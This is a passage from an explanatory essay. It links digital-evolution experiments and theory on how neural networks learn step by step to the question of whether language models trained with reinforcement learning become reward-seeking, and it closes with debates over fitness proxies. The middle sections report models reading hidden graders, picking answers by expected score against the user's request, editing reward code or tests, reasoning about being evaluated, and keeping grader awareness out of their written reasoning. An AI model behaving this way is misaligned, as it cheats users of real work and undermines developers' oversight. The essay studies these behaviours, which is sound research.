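Harmful steps can be much more common in other systems. *From Bad to Good* describes a simulation of 1,000 RNA molecules, in which fitness depended on how closely a molecule's folded shape resembled a target. Nearly a third of the mutations on the successful lineage were harmful when they arose, compared with about 8% in Covert's unrestricted populations. More than half of the harmful mutations in the RNA simulation later became neutral or beneficial because of other mutations.

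These results only slightly weaken the requirement that every step be beneficial. Selection tends to remove a program with a harmful mutation within a few generations, so the mutation that makes up for the damage has to arrive quickly. The experiments give no evidence that a lineage could get through a long series of harmful steps. When only EQU was rewarded, harmful mutations could occur as freely as before, but none of the 50 populations evolved EQU.

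### Whether the researchers stacked the deck

Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a complex function that could be built on simpler, useful ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this, and that EQU never evolved when the simpler functions were not rewarded. This is a good reply because Darwin's claim was conditional on the earlier forms being useful, so the researchers had to test it by making those forms useful in some populations and useless in others.

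The researchers did not specify which functions the programs should acquire first or how to compute them, and they gave no credit for a nearly correct EQU. The programs found many different solutions. But the researchers did set the rewards, which were large. Because the factors multiply, a program that performed all nine functions gained processing time about 34 million times as fast as an equally long program that performed none.

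In *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, Nelson and Sanford (2011) varied the size of the rewards in Avida. When a function raised fitness by about 7.5% or less, no new functions evolved, and populations lost the ones they already had. At about 20%, only half the functions evolved. With Avida's usual rewards, all of them routinely evolved.

The error rate in the 2003 experiment may explain why there would be a threshold. Suppose a function depends on 35 instructions, each with a 0.25% chance of changing in every copy. The chance that all 35 survive a copy is 0.9975³⁵, or about 92%. A program that performs the function would then need an advantage of roughly 9% just to replace the copies in which errors had damaged the function. A smaller advantage could be enough for functions that depend on fewer instructions, or for organisms that copy their genes more accurately.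 Nelson and Sanford's result therefore limits the 2003 finding. An intermediate is "useful" in the sense Darwin's argument requires only if its benefit outweighs the errors that keep breaking it.

Another version of the objection is that nobody in nature sets rewards that rise with the difficulty of the task. Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) tested evolution without such rewards in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*. Their programs obtained resources by performing any of the same nine functions, and a harder function brought no more than an easy one. In half of the populations they added parasites, which were also self-copying programs. A parasite could infect a host only if they shared at least one function, and it then took 80% of the host's processing time.

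EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 host populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without them. Every simple function was useful in the populations without parasites, but once a program could get resources with an easy function, a harder one gave it no further advantage, so selection did little to change its descendants. Rewarding the intermediate steps isn't enough if each one is no better than the last.

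Parasites changed this by making the functions that hosts already used dangerous. A host that switched to a new function escaped infection, at least until parasites acquired that function too. Individual parasites often came to perform four or five functions, including ones that most hosts had abandoned. This made it risky for hosts to cycle between two functions, and the safest choice was usually one that no host had used before. As the easy functions ran out, only harder ones remained.

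Zaman and colleagues checked this explanation by taking the mixture of parasites from halfway through a run and preventing it from evolving further. Hosts facing this fixed mixture evolved harder functions than hosts without parasites, but not as hard as hosts whose parasites could keep evolving. When the researchers instead removed the parasites halfway through, the hosts ended with simpler functions than hosts that kept them. Although the researchers chose the nine functions and the rule for infection, the pressure towards harder functions came from other evolving programs.

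The hosts' genomes also changed in a way that made new functions easier to evolve. Zaman and colleagues tested every possible single-instruction change to the most common host program from each population. Changes that swapped one function for another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites as in hosts that had evolved alone. Such a host could switch functions in one mutation, without first performing both and being exposed to the parasites of each.

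## The matching condition for gradient descent

EQU evolved in Avida when the researchers also rewarded simpler functions, and never when they rewarded EQU alone. Gradient descent depends on intermediate steps in a similar way, and mathematicians have proved this for some simple tasks. The tasks are artificial, but they let researchers define a step precisely and calculate how much harder learning is without it.

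### Why a lone product is hard to learn

Suppose a network receives d inputs, x₁, x₂ and so on, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The network has to learn to predict a fixed function of these inputs, the target, from random examples for which the trainer supplies the target's value. Every function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of inputs. Computer scientists call these products parities. The parity x₁x₂x₃, for example, is +1 when an even number of its three inputs are −1, and −1 otherwise.

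Compare two targets that depend on the same three inputs:

- lone product: x₁x₂x₃
- staircase: x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

To find out whether x₁ by itself gives any clue to the target, multiply the target by x₁ and average over all the inputs. The square of x₁ is always 1, so:

- x₁ × (x₁x₂x₃) = x₂x₃, which averages 0
- x₁ × (x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃) = 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃, which averages 1

Multiplying the lone product by x₂, x₃ or any irrelevant input also gives an average of 0, so checking the inputs one at a time can't reveal which three matter. Checking pairs doesn't help either, since x₁x₂ times the lone product is x₃, which averages 0. In the staircase, checking single inputs does identify x₁.

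The other two inputs of the staircase become visible in turn. A neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight w, and applies a curved function σ to the sum. While the network's output is still close to zero, gradient descent changes w₂ in proportion to

average of [ target × x₂ × σ′(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …) ]

where σ′ is the slope of σ. If all the weights are zero, σ′ is the same for every example and the average is zero for both targets. But on the staircase w₁ soon grows, and then σ′ varies with x₁. Any function of x₁ alone has the form a + bx₁, so the average now includes b times the average of target × x₁x₂, which is 1. As a result w₂ starts to grow, σ′ comes to contain a multiple of x₁x₂, and w₃ can grow too. On the lone product, every weight gets an update of zero at the start, so nothing ever moves.

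The error follows the same pattern. A network that always outputs 0 has an average squared error of 3 on the staircase, and learning the terms in order lowers it to 2, then 1, then 0. On the lone product, the same network has an error of 1, and a network that outputs x₁ or x₁x₂ has an error of 2.

### The staircase experiment

In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) compared the two kinds of target in a larger network. They trained the same five-layer network, with 30 inputs and the same settings, separately on a single product of ten inputs and on a staircase that builds up to that product one input at a time. The network learned the staircase almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the single product, which was one of about 30 million possible ten-input products. They measured the network during training and found that it learned the staircase's terms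 in order of length, ending with the ten-input product it could not learn when trained on that product alone.

The full staircase is harder to write down than its last term, and a network that has learned the staircase has also learned that term. The staircase is easier to learn than the last term alone only because fitting each shorter term lowers the error. The rewards in Avida worked similarly, although the researchers gave each function its own reward.

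Abbe and colleagues then defined a general staircase property, which requires every product of two or more inputs in the target to contain another of the target's products with exactly one fewer input. They proved that a network can learn any such target in time that grows polynomially with the number of inputs, the number of terms and the size of the coefficients. Their proof covers an unusual procedure that trains a sparsely connected network one neuron at a time, whereas the experiment used ordinary training.

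### How many new inputs a step can add

The property is stricter than necessary. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) requires only that the products can be ordered so that each one adds at most one input that no earlier product contained. The target x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ meets this requirement because the four-input product adds no new inputs, even though the target has no three-input product. The target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ fails because x₃ and x₄ first appear together.

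The result concerns two-layer networks that see each example once, and targets that depend on a small, fixed number of the d inputs. If the number of examples grows only in proportion to d, the merged-staircase property is necessary for learning. It is also nearly sufficient, failing only for targets whose coefficients cancel exactly, as they can in some symmetric cases. Methods that don't change their internal features during training need on the order of d³ examples for both x₁x₂x₃ and its staircase, so they gain nothing from the intermediate terms. The staircase helps the network because it can build new features from those it has already learned.

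The condition restricts which inputs may appear together for the first time, but it doesn't make any particular product essential. Similarly, EQU in Avida did not depend on any particular simpler function.

A target that fails the condition may still be learnable, but with more training. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, defined the "leap" of a target as the largest number of new inputs that any product introduces at once, when the products are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. They estimated that a target of leap k takes about d^(k−1) training steps, or about d steps if k is 1. The table applies their formula to three targets that all end in the same product of eight inputs.

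| Target | Leap | Steps, roughly | With d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂…x₈ | 8 | d⁷ | 10¹⁴ |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₁x₂…x₈ | 4 | d³ | 10⁶ |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂…x₈ | 1 | d | 100 |

The figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they are useful for comparing the targets but not for predicting running times. A single intermediate term halfway up reduces the estimate by a factor of a hundred million.

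In one of their experiments, a network with 100 inputs learned a target whose products had one, five, nine and fourteen inputs. The error stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the network found the next group of inputs. The lengths of the flat periods roughly matched the leaps of four, four and five. The general formula is still a conjecture, but Abbe and colleagues proved it for a class of targets with normally distributed inputs, for two-layer networks and a modified form of training. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) analyses a smaller case, in which the target is itself the sum of two neurons. The direction halfway between the two neurons has leap 1 and gives a strong signal from the start, while the direction that separates them has leap 2 and gives a weaker signal, so the network learns it later.

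### A formal link to natural selection

The resemblance to evolution has a mathematical basis. In 2009 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a model that treats an organism as a function from circumstances to responses. An ideal function gives the best response to each circumstance, and an organism's fitness is how closely its function agrees with the ideal one on average. Random mutations change the organism's function, and selection keeps the better variants.

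A separate line of theory studies learners that can only ask correlational queries, in which the learner proposes a function and receives the approximate average of that function times the target. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) explains that a class of targets is evolvable in Valiant's model if and only if an algorithm can learn it efficiently with such queries. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) credits Vitaly Feldman with proving this in 2008.

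Gradient descent on squared error gets nearly the same information, because its update depends on the target only through averages of the target times the slopes of the network's output. So both processes have trouble with lone products, for the reason in the hand calculation: a guess that includes nine of the right ten inputs has exactly zero correlation with the target, the same as a guess that includes none. If the target is instead "all of these inputs are +1", a guess that includes some of the right inputs agrees with the target more often than chance, and the agreement improves as the guess does. *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025) notes that such targets are evolvable when inputs are uniformly random, while parities are not.

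The equivalence holds for idealised versions of both processes. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), noisy gradient descent that uses averages over all possible examples needs either exponentially many steps or exponentially little noise to learn parities of unrestricted length. Ordinary training uses individual examples and precise arithmetic, which can carry more information than averages do. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved that ordinary training can imitate any efficient method of learning from examples if the network is specially constructed. But such a network has the method it imitates designed into it, which is why the staircase papers consider only networks whose parts all start out alike.

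### Progress that the error does not show

Ordinary networks can also learn a lone product if it is short and they train for long enough. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 network designs, some ordinary and some unusual, on products of two, three or four inputs out of 10, 20 or 30. With each design, standard training reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the attempts for at least one learning rate. The number of steps rose steeply with the length of the product, roughly as a power of the number of inputs, which is consistent with the failure on ten inputs out of 30.

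The error usually stayed at chance level for most of the training and then fell quickly. Several observations count against this being a random search that eventually gets lucky, although it looks like one. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but Barak and colleagues saw no such early successes in a million trials. The time a network took depended mainly on its starting weights and much less on which examples it saw. Making the network wider also stopped helping beyond a certain point, whereas a random search should keep getting faster when more neurons search in parallel.

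They showed that the starting weights can make the relevant inputs detectable. The hand calculation above gave zero because all the weights were zero. Suppose instead that a neuron starts with every weight equal to 1, and that σ outputs the sum when it is positive and 0 otherwise. With five inputs and the target x₁x₂, the first update raises w₁ and w₂ by 3/16 each, in units of the step size, and lowers the other three weights by 1/16 each. The neuron can't compute x₁x₂ by itself, but the two relevant inputs now have the largest weights.

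The difference between the updates shrinks as the number of inputs, d, or the length of the product, k, grows, and is around d^(−(k−1)/2). Detecting it requires averaging over roughly d^(k−1) examples. With enough examples in one batch, the right inputs can emerge in a single step, but with small batches the network needs many steps to accumulate the same evidence. Barak and colleagues tracked this by measuring how far the weights had moved from their starting values, which grew steadily while the error was flat. For one idealised network, they proved that training spends nearly all its time at an error rate of at least 49%.

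The staircase results are therefore compatible with gradient descent learning a complex function whose parts bring no visible improvement. Without intermediate terms, the gradient can still point in the right direction, but it is so weak that the training needed grows exponentially with the number of factors in the product.

### Deeper networks and larger building blocks

In a staircase that adds one input at a time, the products grow slowly. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, studied targets in which each new product can combine several earlier ones. Their main example contains products of two inputs, such as x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, then products of four that each join two of these pairs, then products of eight, up to the product of all the inputs. With 1,024 inputs, this takes ten rounds of doubling. They proved that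 a network with one more layer than the number of rounds can learn such targets efficiently. Each layer forms combinations of the products found so far and keeps only those that help to predict the target. Under some conditions on its weights and neurons, a network with a fixed number of layers cannot even approximate these targets once the number of inputs is large.

Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, reached a similar conclusion for normally distributed inputs. Their targets reduce the inputs to a smaller set of intermediate quantities, then combine those into a single number. A three-layer network can recover the intermediate quantities first, which leaves a smaller problem for the next layer. In their main example, the network needs about d^1.5 examples, while a method with fixed features needs about d² to learn even the simplest part of the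 target.

In these two papers, as in the staircase experiment, the target contains the intermediate steps. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) considers a trainer who supplies them as separate labels, which is closer to what the Avida researchers did with their rewards. The simplest labels are easy functions of the input, and each later label is an easy function of earlier ones. For example, a trainer who wants a network to recognise cars might also label wheels, windows and dark areas. The network can learn all the labels efficiently without being told their order or which ones depend on which. Such a hierarchy can lead to any function that a circuit of reasonable size can compute, including a cryptographic function that would probably be impossible to learn from its own labels alone.

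### Limits of the theorems

Most of these proofs, including those for the deep hierarchies, assume the network is trained one layer at a time, and Ren and colleagues list training all the layers together as an open problem. Training them together might succeed more often. Barak and colleagues found a case in which a deep network learned a parity almost perfectly when its layers were trained together, even though layer-by-layer training did no better than chance.

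Most of the theorems also assume independent inputs, but real inputs are seldom independent. If x₂ and x₃ agree 60% of the time, x₂x₃ averages 0.2, so x₁ has a correlation of 0.2 with x₁x₂x₃, which a network can detect at once. Real tasks may therefore contain intermediate signals that nobody deliberately added.

More importantly for reward-seeking, all these networks learn from labelled data. A label gives the network the right answer whatever it predicted, while reinforcement learning provides information only about actions the agent took. A network trained on reward can therefore miss a useful step either because the step brings too little reward or because the network never tries it, and the theorems cover only the first problem. They also concern which function a network computes, and no theorem about fitting the target can distinguish between two agents that have different motives but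 behave identically throughout training.

### Crossing a stretch where no step pays

Natural selection can sometimes cross an unrewarded stretch because a population contains many variants at once. *The Rate at Which Asexual Populations Cross Fitness Valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) analysed traits that need several mutations, each harmful or neutral alone but beneficial together. In a large population, the second mutation usually arises in a small lineage that carries the first, so the first doesn't have to spread through the whole population. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* calls this process stochastic tunnelling.

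As a rough calculation, suppose a mutation reduces the number of offspring by 10%. One mutant then leaves an average of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 copies, including itself, before its line dies out. In a population of a million, if each mutation has a one in a million chance of occurring per birth, one new mutant appears per generation. Its ten copies have a combined chance of one in 100,000 of producing the second mutation, so the pair arises about once every 100,000 generations. If the trait needs a third mutation and the pair is as harmful as the first mutation alone, the wait becomes about ten billion generations. Weissman and colleagues found that large populations may cross such fitness valleys even when there is a route on which every mutation is beneficial, and that crossing becomes much less likely below a certain population size.

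Gradient descent usually trains a single network, so there is no minority of worse variants in which a second change could occur. The random choice of examples can temporarily push the weights in unhelpful directions, but the evidence from parities suggests that networks don't succeed through this random movement. Gradient descent has the advantage of calculating the effects of a small change to each weight all at once, and it can add up many faint pushes in the same direction.

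A flat stretch of the loss landscape can seriously hinder gradient descent even when there is no valley to cross. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) describes a type of network for which the parity of all the inputs creates no misleading low points, at least among solutions with the smallest possible weights. Gradient descent still can't learn parities in general in a number of steps polynomial in the number of inputs.

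On the other hand, gradient descent can use benefits that selection would lose. In Nelson and Sanford's Avida runs, functions with small benefits did not evolve, probably because copying errors kept breaking them. Gradient descent doesn't make random copying errors, so it can learn functions with much smaller benefits if training includes enough examples to detect them. Halving the benefit roughly quadruples the number of examples needed.

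## Whether reward-seeking can be reached by small rewarded steps

A language model learning to program by reinforcement learning is rewarded when its code passes automatic tests. Such a model could become reward-seeking gradually. It might learn to keep working until the tests pass, then to notice which outputs the tests check, then to consider what the grader rewards, and finally to choose whatever it expects to score highest. This sequence is a hypothesis, because nobody has traced it inside a network. It is plausible only if each habit raises reward before the next one exists, just as each short term of a staircase function lowers the error.

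### From passing tests to choosing by score

A model trained on a lot of code can already write functions, run them and interpret error messages. To make it persist until the tests pass, reinforcement learning only has to strengthen its use of those skills, and the benefit is immediate because passing earns the reward. This fails when the tasks are so hard that no attempt ever passes, because every attempt then earns zero reward and the policy-gradient rule leaves the model unchanged.

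A model can notice what the tests check by reusing its ability to read code, since tests are code. Suppose a user asks for a list of names in alphabetical order, without saying where names in capital letters should go, and the tests require them first. The model will get this right if it has read the tests, but otherwise it may not. Reading the tests can therefore raise the score when the request is ambiguous, or when the model can't handle every case and needs to know which ones count. It adds nothing to the score when the request is clear and the model can satisfy all of it.

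A model might also stop at this point. Højmark and colleagues note that it could learn a narrow trick, such as always skipping difficult tests, without acquiring a general drive towards reward.

When the model can't see the checks, either because the tests are hidden or because the grader is another AI system, it has to predict them, so considering what the grader rewards becomes useful. The model has practiced something similar, because predicting human text often involves working out what an examiner, editor or customer would want. In a March 2026 post about how its models reason during training, OpenAI describes a model given an impossible programming task. The model wondered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its answer, and whether they would detect its way around the requirements.

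A model with no intention of cheating also benefits from thinking about hidden tests, because a good guess about them helps it remember to handle unusual inputs. But a wrong guess can lead the model away from a correct solution, and when a task is simple and fully described, there is nothing to guess.

The model can reuse its method for comparing program repairs when choosing by expected score. It already predicts how each repair would affect the tests, and now it would predict how each would affect the score. Højmark and colleagues show a late snapshot of o3 doing this. A user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the request revealed a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model gave an even number. The researchers picked this example by hand, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

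The last step, choosing solutions by their predicted score, is the hardest to reward because on most tasks the best solution also gets the best score. Choosing this way earns more reward only when the tests and the request conflict, and only if the model predicts the grader well enough.

For example, suppose the tests contradict the request in 5% of tasks. In those tasks, a model that follows the score earns 1 and a model that follows the request earns 0. Suppose also that the score-follower misjudges the grader in 2% of the other tasks and loses a reward that the request-follower would have earned. On average, the score-follower gains 0.05 per task and loses 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019, for a net gain of 0.031. If the tests contradict the request in only 1% of tasks, it gains 0.01 and loses about 0.02, so following the score lowers its reward. The two policies earn the same reward when just under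 2% of tasks are faulty. Developers can therefore discourage this step by repairing their tests, but a model that gets better at predicting graders needs fewer faulty tests to gain from it.

Turner describes another obstacle in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that an agent that cares about putting rubbish away would realise that it would stop doing so if it came to care about reward instead, so it would avoid the experiences that would change it. This might stop a capable agent from seizing its reward button, since that is a conspicuous and deliberate act. It is less likely to stop the sequence described here, because a model that thinks about hidden tests while repairing a program isn't deciding to change its values, and training strengthens the habit without the model making that decision.

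### How rare a thought can be before training misses it

Each habit also has to occur before reward can strengthen it. Suppose that some line of thought, such as asking what the grader will check, always raises the reward, and that training raises the thought's odds by 10% each time it occurs. The table compares a thought that occurs once in a thousand attempts with one that occurs once in a million.

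| Starting frequency | Average wait for the first occurrence | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one | Attempts until the thought is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 11,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 11 million |

The last column is the sum of the waits. The first occurrence takes 1,000 attempts. Each occurrence makes the thought 10% more frequent, so the second takes about 909 more attempts, the third about 826, and so on. The total is 1,000 × (1 + 1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + …), or 11,000. The frequency doubles every seven or eight occurrences, so the first doubling takes about 5,500 attempts, the second about 2,750, and each later one half as many as the one before.

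A training run of 100,000 attempts would therefore make the more common thought a regular habit, but the rarer one would have about a 90% chance of never occurring, however useful it might be. This calculation is simplified because it treats each thought as separate from everything else the model does.

Earlier habits can make later ones more frequent. A model that never looks at tests might think about its grader once in a million attempts. If it reads the tests on nearly every task, it constantly has text about checking and scoring in its context, and it might think about its grader once in a thousand attempts. So reading tests can lead to thoughts about the grader even if it has only a small benefit of its own.

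### What a pretrained model already has

Before reinforcement learning begins, developers pretrain a language model on human text that includes programming manuals, advice on passing exams and papers about reinforcement learning. The model can therefore already explain what a test, a grader or a reward is, the case Turner had not analysed.

Pretraining supplies the parts of reward-seeking without supplying the motive. A model can describe a grader without caring about its score. Similarly, the *E. coli* in Lenski's experiment carried the gene for a working citrate transporter for 31,000 generations without using it when oxygen was present. Pretraining keeps the concept of a grader because it helps predict text, and reinforcement learning can then put that concept to a different use.

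This largely answers the objection that thoughts about reward must exist before training can reinforce them, because some exist before training on reward starts. In a footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner expects training to change a network more easily in ways that build on concepts it already has, which suggests why these thoughts might spread. For example, an animal that already runs from wolves can quickly learn, after one fright from a bear, to run from large furry animals in general. By the same reasoning, a network that already has the concept of a grader should learn to use that concept more easily than a network that would have to form it first.

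The belief experiment by Højmark and colleagues helps separate the concept from the motive. Their invented documents described what the grader and other authorities preferred, but never showed an AI acting on those preferences. The early and late snapshots of o3 received the same information, but the late one's behaviour changed far more in response.

Højmark and colleagues tested whether the explanation could be that later snapshots absorb documents better, using harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. They set the grader's supposed preference against that of users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law, and also set those three against one another. Across four snapshots and 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew, while choices in the conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little. Better absorption of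 documents should have affected both. The growth was clear on short programming problems and on the promise-keeping task, but mixed on two of the other main sets, and all of it comes from a single training run.

### Turner's blue wall

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner anticipated the question of why an agent wouldn't think about reward early in training and then have that thought strengthened. He replied with a parallel question: why wouldn't an agent that puts rubbish away in a blue room think "if putting rubbish away will lead to the wall being blue, then pick it up", and have that thought strengthened? He then asked why anyone should consider either possibility at all.

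The policy-gradient rule gives a way to compare the two thoughts. If a single weight sets the probability *p* of a thought through the logistic curve, then:

average update ∝ p(1 − p) × (average reward with the thought − average reward without it)

The wall is blue whatever the agent does, so thinking about its colour can't help the agent choose between actions. Attempts that include the thought succeed no more often than attempts that don't. Individual successes will sometimes strengthen the thought, but over many attempts these changes average out to zero. Reward depends on what the agent does, so a thought about reward can improve its choices.

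The comparison with the wall is therefore unfair, but Turner's point has a stronger version. Thoughts about the rubbish can also improve the agent's choices, so the rule favours neither these nor thoughts about reward while reward and task coincide, as in his example of the red object. Thoughts about reward gain an advantage only when they lead to a higher-scoring action than thoughts about the task do, which can happen when tests are hidden, ambiguous or wrong.

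Turner also had good reason to ask why anyone would consider the hypothesis if the agent is a network with random weights. Such a network is no more likely to represent its reward than the colour of the wall. A pretrained language model is different, because text about programming mentions tests far more often than walls.

There is some direct evidence that thoughts about graders raise reward. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Fable 5, which describes researchers suppressing an internal representation related to graders during training tasks. The model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, as the formula requires, although suppressing a representation can also damage other abilities that share it.

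### What happened in trained models

In an early test of this idea, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks they had designed with increasingly serious loopholes. The series began with flattering a user's political views and went on to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The researchers then gave the models a new task that let them edit the code that computed the reward. Models trained on the whole series sometimes did so, but in fewer than 1% of attempts. Training the models not to exploit the easier loopholes made this rarer but did not eliminate it.

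As in Avida, the researchers chose the intermediate steps and rewarded them, so the experiment shows that such steps can lead further but not that ordinary training contains them. Even the low rates matter, because a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand attempts is frequent enough for training to strengthen it if it is rewarded.

Evidence from ordinary training came a year later. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined snapshots from the o3 training run that the belief experiment later used. Højmark and colleagues, several of whom worked on that paper, recall many cases of models reasoning explicitly about how to pass coding tests and get a high score. Some snapshots often searched for the grading program and read it, though nobody had designed a series of loopholes to teach them this.

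The March 2026 post by OpenAI followed the same run over time. It uses "metagaming" for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the situation described in the task. This reasoning became more common during the run, both on tests of difficult engineering work and on tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). In the alignment tests, the share of samples that mentioned possibly being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the run included no alignment tasks. Words such as "scoreboard" and "watchers" were rare at first but later appeared often as terms for whatever might be judging the model.

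The model also came to write more about reward on a test where the length of its reasoning stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the growth. OpenAI saw similar growth in more recent models. But the 2% at the start shows that some of this reasoning was already present, so neither the post nor the belief experiment explains how it first arose.

OpenAI also reports that successful cheating stayed very rare across the training tasks. If so, successful cheating probably doesn't explain why the reasoning about graders spread. It may have spread because predicting hidden checks also helps with honest solutions, as the step-by-step account suggests, but OpenAI did not measure whether attempts with such reasoning earned more reward.

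More reasoning about reward doesn't always change what a model does. On a test that tempts the model to give a safety board false answers, the model considered more and more possibilities about what the test rewarded, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. In another test, it came to mention being evaluated more often when a high score would prevent its deployment, but not when a low score would. Its reasoning in that test depended on the incentives, which is closer to choosing by expected outcome.

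The best evidence that one habit can lead to the next comes from an experiment on models deliberately trained to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two openly available models on coding tasks, rewarding any solution that passed the tests. Both learned to alter the tests. Højmark and colleagues then applied their belief experiment to an unrelated style choice, which of two ways to build a list in Python. On average, training to cheat increased the effect of the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

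So a habit that earned reward in one particular way brought with it a broader tendency to do whatever the grader rewards. The effect was smaller in Kimi K2.5, so its size varies between models. It may also have been smaller because the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, and Kimi K2.5 comes from a different company. Redwood had independently noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly.

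A model's written reasoning can leave out its awareness of a grader. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt never mentioned grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

The same problem makes it hard to tell whether later training removes the habit. OpenAI compared o3 before and after the rest of its training, which included safety training. On a test that tempts the model to falsify records, reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On an impossible programming task, such reasoning barely declined, from 62.1% to 58.3%. OpenAI could not yet say whether the model in the first test had begun to behave well for the intended reasons or had only stopped writing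 down its thoughts about the grader.

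## Sugar, sex and status as stand-ins for fitness

Even if training can build reward-seeking step by step, reward-seeking might not replace the habits it grew out of. Turner doubts that it would, because selection favoured inclusive fitness throughout human evolution and people ended up wanting particular things rather than fitness itself. The example comes from evolutionary anthropology and psychology, where researchers spent much of the 1980s arguing about how closely human behaviour follows fitness and what a close match would prove.

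### Carrying out adaptations or maximising fitness

Human behavioural ecologists study how people's behaviour affects the number of descendants they leave. One of them, Robin Dunbar, suggested in 1988 that the variety of social systems within a species could come from applying a single rule, such as rearing as many offspring to maturity as possible, under different conditions.

The anthropologist Donald Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, argued that the brain could not contain a rule to maximise fitness. He compared such a rule to a chess program that contains only the instruction "win", which doesn't pick out any move. In his view, selection builds mechanisms that respond to particular features of the world. For example, selection could not have given men a detector for a woman's age, only one for visible features that had long gone along with age. Women who use contraception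 tend to keep the youthful features for longer than ancestral women did, so the same mechanism now gives different results. Symons concluded that fitness-maximising is "instantiated nowhere", neither in the organism nor in the process that shaped it.

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (1990) held in *The Past Explains the Present* that behaviour promotes fitness today only where the present resembles the past in the ways that matter to an evolved mechanism. They also explained why it is easy to assume that animals aim at what selection favours. Selection and some brain mechanisms both work by a kind of feedback, so they look alike. In selection, designs that reproduce well become more common, while the brain mechanisms steer behaviour towards a state that the brain represents. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes Tooby and Cosmides's best-known statement of their view: "Individual organisms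 are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." The wiki adds that if taste buds aimed at fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

The behavioural ecologists had already gathered evidence that behaviour often comes close to maximising fitness. Napoleon Chagnon found that among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, men who had killed had more children on average than other men of the same age. John and Stamati Crook concluded from family records that Tibetan polyandry, in which one woman has several husbands, promotes fitness under certain local conditions. Richard Alexander thought culture had served genetic fitness imperfectly, but more closely than anyone would have imagined. Few of these researchers believed that people consciously strive for fitness. According to Symons, they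 vehemently denied it, and some argued that people spread their genes more successfully if they don't know they are doing it.

Symons thought that the correlations, even if accurate, were very weak evidence about motives. People who step out of the way of trucks probably leave more descendants than people who don't, but nobody would infer from this that they want descendants or have an evolved truck detector. A person with many separate drives and a person who wanted only fitness would behave alike wherever the drives promote fitness. Researchers can tell them apart only where the drives no longer promote fitness, so Symons treated new environments as natural experiments.

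One of Symons's examples is the use of tobacco and cannabis among the Efe, foragers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who acquired both only recently. About half the men and a third of the women smoked. The anthropologist Robert Bailey had known Efe to walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back the same day to get a supply that would last twelve hours. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods, and Efe men with more goods were more likely to obtain wives. Symons saw no reason to expect the kind of hidden benefit that a behavioural ecologist might look for, since the drugs act on brain mechanisms that evolved without them.

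Symons has the better argument about motives. But the behavioural ecologists' evidence still matters, because a drive can be a proxy for fitness only if it once correlated with fitness. The two kinds of evidence differ in quality for sugar, sex and status.

### Sugar

The sweet receptor on the tongue consists of two proteins, T1R2 and T1R3, which together respond to sugars. Newborns already like sweet tastes, and human milk is sweet. For ancestors who sometimes went hungry, ripe fruit and honey were rich sources of energy, so a liking for sweetness would have helped them survive and reproduce. Differences between species provide some indirect evidence for this.

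Cats are indifferent to sugar. In 2005, Xia Li and colleagues reported that this is because the cat's gene for T1R2 is broken. It lacks a stretch of 247 DNA letters and contains signals that end the protein too early. Tigers and cheetahs lack the same stretch, so the damage probably dates from a common ancestor. The gene for T1R3 still works, and T1R3 is also part of another receptor, which detects amino acids, the building blocks of the protein in meat.

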